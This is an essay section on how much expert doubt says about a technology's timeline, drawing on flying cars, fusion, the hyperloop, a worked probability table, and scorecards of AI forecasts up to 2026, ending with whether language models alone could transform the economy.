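Yudkowsky argues that experts' doubts are not good evidence that a technology is far off. When Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi thought success was remote, they knew only that they couldn't yet see how to achieve it, which feels the same whether success is two years away or fifty. He adds that most experts are not at the front of their field, while progress depends on the few people who know the most. Researchers also tend to judge a problem by how hard it is with this year's tools, which can improve quickly. He estimated in 2017 that one student could do in a week what the whole field of neural networks could barely do five years earlier.

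He did not claim that doubt shows a technology is near. People also said flight was decades away when it actually was.

A reader of the essay pointed out that such forecasts need not be mistakes. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. Similarly, if a breakthrough has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, the average wait is always 20 years, but the chance of it arriving within five years is always about 23%. Fermi's 10% for a chain reaction may have been a good estimate followed by an unlikely result.

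### Flying cars, fusion and the hyperloop

Henry Ford predicted in 1940 that a combined aeroplane and car was coming. Moulton Taylor flew one in 1949, and American regulators approved it in 1956, but he built only about six. By mid-2026, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, "flying car" had come to mean an electric helicopter without wheels, and none was in commercial service. One company had sold six single-seaters at $4 million each. The original kind of flying car worked but didn't spread, probably because a machine that has to carry wings on the road and bumpers in the air is bad at both driving and flying.

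With fusion, the experts were too hopeful. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who was chairing a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way "within the next two decades", a remark quoted in *Fusion history beyond the fiascos*. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, says this came true in a sense, because within 20 years researchers had confined hot fuel in machines called tokamaks and detected neutrons from it. But a power station has to produce more energy than it uses. Physicists measure progress towards that with the gain:

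Q = energy released by fusion ÷ energy delivered to the fuel

In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser light to a target, which released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The ratio of fusion energy to laser energy, called Q, was about 1.5. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the fusion energy was about 1% of the electricity used.

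In August 2026 that was still the only machine to have passed Q = 1, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a blog post by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which hopes its own machine will be next. Helion, a company backed by Sam Altman, had planned to generate electricity by 2028. *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported in September that the company was hedging, and Heatmap's *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026) gave its new target as full power by the end of 2030. Fusion companies have raised $14.2 billion since 2021 but have yet to prove the technology at commercial scale, according to *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (Marshall, 2026). Fusion power may still come, but it is already 50 years later than Bhabha forecast.

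The doubters seem to have been right about the hyperloop, which would carry passengers in capsules through a tube with most of the air removed. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no commercially viable passenger system would exist by 2050. Nobody had demonstrated most of the parts, and engineers would have to work out problems such as how to rescue people from a capsule stuck a hundred miles from a station. Brooks now says that the last hyperloop company has gone out of business.

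Brooks judges a technology by how much of it people already build and use, rather than by whether experts believe in it. Electric cars and reusable rockets were comparatively easy because engineers had decades of experience with most of the parts. If nobody has demonstrated something even in a laboratory, he expects it to take a very long time. This rule works well for the hyperloop but badly for the nuclear reactor, which nobody had demonstrated in 1938 but was running on an industrial scale by 1945. By this rule, the further spread of language models, which hundreds of millions of people already use, is more likely than the arrival of general household robots. The rule is less useful for predicting an ability that no system has yet shown, such as learning a job over several years.

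### How much should dismissal count?

Suppose that 20% of proposed technologies eventually succeed. Experts at first dismiss 80% of those that succeed and 95% of those that fail. These figures are invented for illustration. Out of 1,000 proposals, they give:

| | Dismissed at first | Not dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Fail | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

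Of the 920 that experts dismissed, 160 succeed:

chance of success after dismissal = 160 / 920 ≈ 17%

On these figures, dismissal by experts lowers the estimated chance of success only from 20% to about 17%. Yudkowsky is then right that doubt is weak evidence, but it is still evidence against the technology. Dismissal could raise the estimate only if experts dismissed good ideas more often than bad ones.

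More stories like the Wrights' would help estimate only one of these numbers, the 80% assumed for how often experts dismiss technologies that succeed. If the true figure is only 30%, dismissal lowers a technology's chance of success to about 7%, which is a serious warning. Nobody has compiled a full list of past proposals and what experts said about each, so nobody knows whether 80% or 30% is closer to the truth. Failures are hard to count because few people write books about them. Technologies that improved gradually, such as contact lenses and weather forecasts, are also missing from the usual stories because no dramatic moment proved anyone wrong.

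The experts' reasons for doubting a technology can be much more informative than the fact that they doubted it. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion, but no law of physics ruled out flight, and Newcomb's argument against it had a gap that an engineer could find. The equivalent for language models is to test each claim about what they can't learn.

Language models are also an odd example of a dismissed technology. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been forecasting AGI, or something close to it, within a few years, whereas Yudkowsky expected the heads of major AI groups to go on playing it down until the very end. In the invented table, half of the technologies that experts did not dismiss succeed. Actual opinion about language models is divided, so they don't fit neatly in either column.

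### The same stories favour the rivals

LeCun's supporters can compare him to Theodore Maiman, who built his laser from ruby when others had ruled it out, or to the researchers who kept working on neural networks when most of the field had given up on them. If past dismissals are a reason to take language models seriously, they are just as good a reason to consider world models, Sutton's learning from experience and every other approach that most of the field neglects.

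If only one approach can become the main route to transformative AI, the chances of the different approaches add up to at most 100%, so the argument can't raise all of them. Because it applies equally to each approach, it gives no reason to prefer any, but it may still be a reason to fund several at once.

Korzekwa's finding that experts disagree about methods until the breakthrough is therefore better evidence that the winning method is hard to pick than that the date is hard to predict. Early in 1960, a physicist could have correctly predicted a laser within the year while expecting the wrong material to work. Brooks did something similar with AI in January 2018, when he predicted that the field's next big thing beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that the key paper was already out. In Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he counts language models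 as a success for that prediction, since the paper introducing the transformer had appeared in June 2017, though he admits he had no idea that language models would be the big thing. The scoring is generous, because language models are themselves a form of deep learning, but the prediction still shows how a forecaster can get the timing roughly right without knowing the method.

### How forecasts about AI have done

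Forecasts about AI are more relevant than forecasts about aeroplanes. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18.

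| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
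| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd gave the last of these only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, even though he was more bullish than most people. He says he didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. Near the bottom of a test, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just made the first gain may soon make the second.

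This is strong evidence that people underestimated AI in 2025 and 2026, but the errors in the six rows are not independent, because anyone who expected the faster trend to fade would have guessed too low on mathematics, coding and time horizons. Experts haven't always expected progress to be too slow. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 look back at a survey from 2016, found that researchers' predictions for 32 milestones had been about right overall. The 2022 survey may have been less accurate. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* noted that experts in the 2022 survey placed several milestones about five years away, and that ChatGPT reached them within months.

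The most optimistic forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it has. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on their scenario's numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later revised that figure to about 75%. At that pace, three years of the scenario would take four. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) found that only one of five settled predictions had come true by August. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's claim that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably rasher than most.

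### What sceptics said AI could not do

Some of the sceptics' clearest mistakes involve language and mathematics. In a 2022 podcast interview, LeCun gave the example that when someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. He thought no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. GPT-4 answered the question correctly the next year. It could have learned the answer from discussions of LeCun's remark, but today's models handle many new questions of this kind. In July 2025 the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt was one of the few people to foresee AI's success in mathematics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

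In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville writes that a year earlier he had thought language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, because they didn't seem good at producing insights near the limits of human knowledge. Their solutions to open mathematics problems changed his mind. By August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a major forecasting tournament. De Neufville works with a company that builds such agents, but the rankings are public.

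Sceptics have done much better on robots. Shortly before writing his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. One answer was scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system knows what a word such as "it" refers to in a sentence like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The other was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. Language models passed 90% on Winograd schemas in 2019, soon after the two years were up. Nearly ten years after the panel, no company sells a robot that can reliably put away the dishes in any home.

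In 2018, Brooks predicted that before 2028 nobody would deploy a robot that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, or one that could carry a parcel from a van to just inside a front door. He was confident enough to declare both predictions correct in mid-2026, 18 months early. By then, he hadn't seen a reliable demonstration of even one of the tasks for elderly people.

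Marcus's best-known list of predictions covers both kinds of work. In 2022 he offered Musk a bet that AI would still be unable to do most of a list of five tasks by 2029. They included cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen and converting any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that software could check. The cooking task still looks hard, but the proof task now looks within reach, since nearly half of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with code for a proof checker.

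### Does underestimation mean that language models are enough?

A record of underestimating something is a good reason to raise the next forecast of the same kind. Someone whose FrontierMath forecast was far too low should expect faster progress on the next mathematics benchmark than they otherwise would. That error is not by itself a reason to raise forecasts for household robots, where the sceptics were right, or for the economy. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

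The claim that language models are enough is also harder to satisfy, because they would have to gain every ability that a transformation needs. Suppose, to use invented numbers again, that there are five such abilities, each independent of the others, and a sceptic gives language models a 60% chance of gaining each. If Todd's results persuade the sceptic to raise every figure to 80%, the chance of gaining all five rises from 8% to 33%. Even after this large change, the sceptic would think it more likely than not that at least one ability will be missing. Todd's results also give little reason to raise the figure for an ability such as handling a wet plate.

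The systems that beat the forecasts relied on reinforcement learning and often on tools, as well as on text prediction, so the forecasters did not underestimate text prediction alone. The record therefore fits Hassabis's view, that language models are a core that needs other parts, about as well as it fits Amodei's.

Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics and coding, which AI research relies on. This gives more support to the idea that language models could help build what they lack, in which case they would not need to gain all five abilities themselves.
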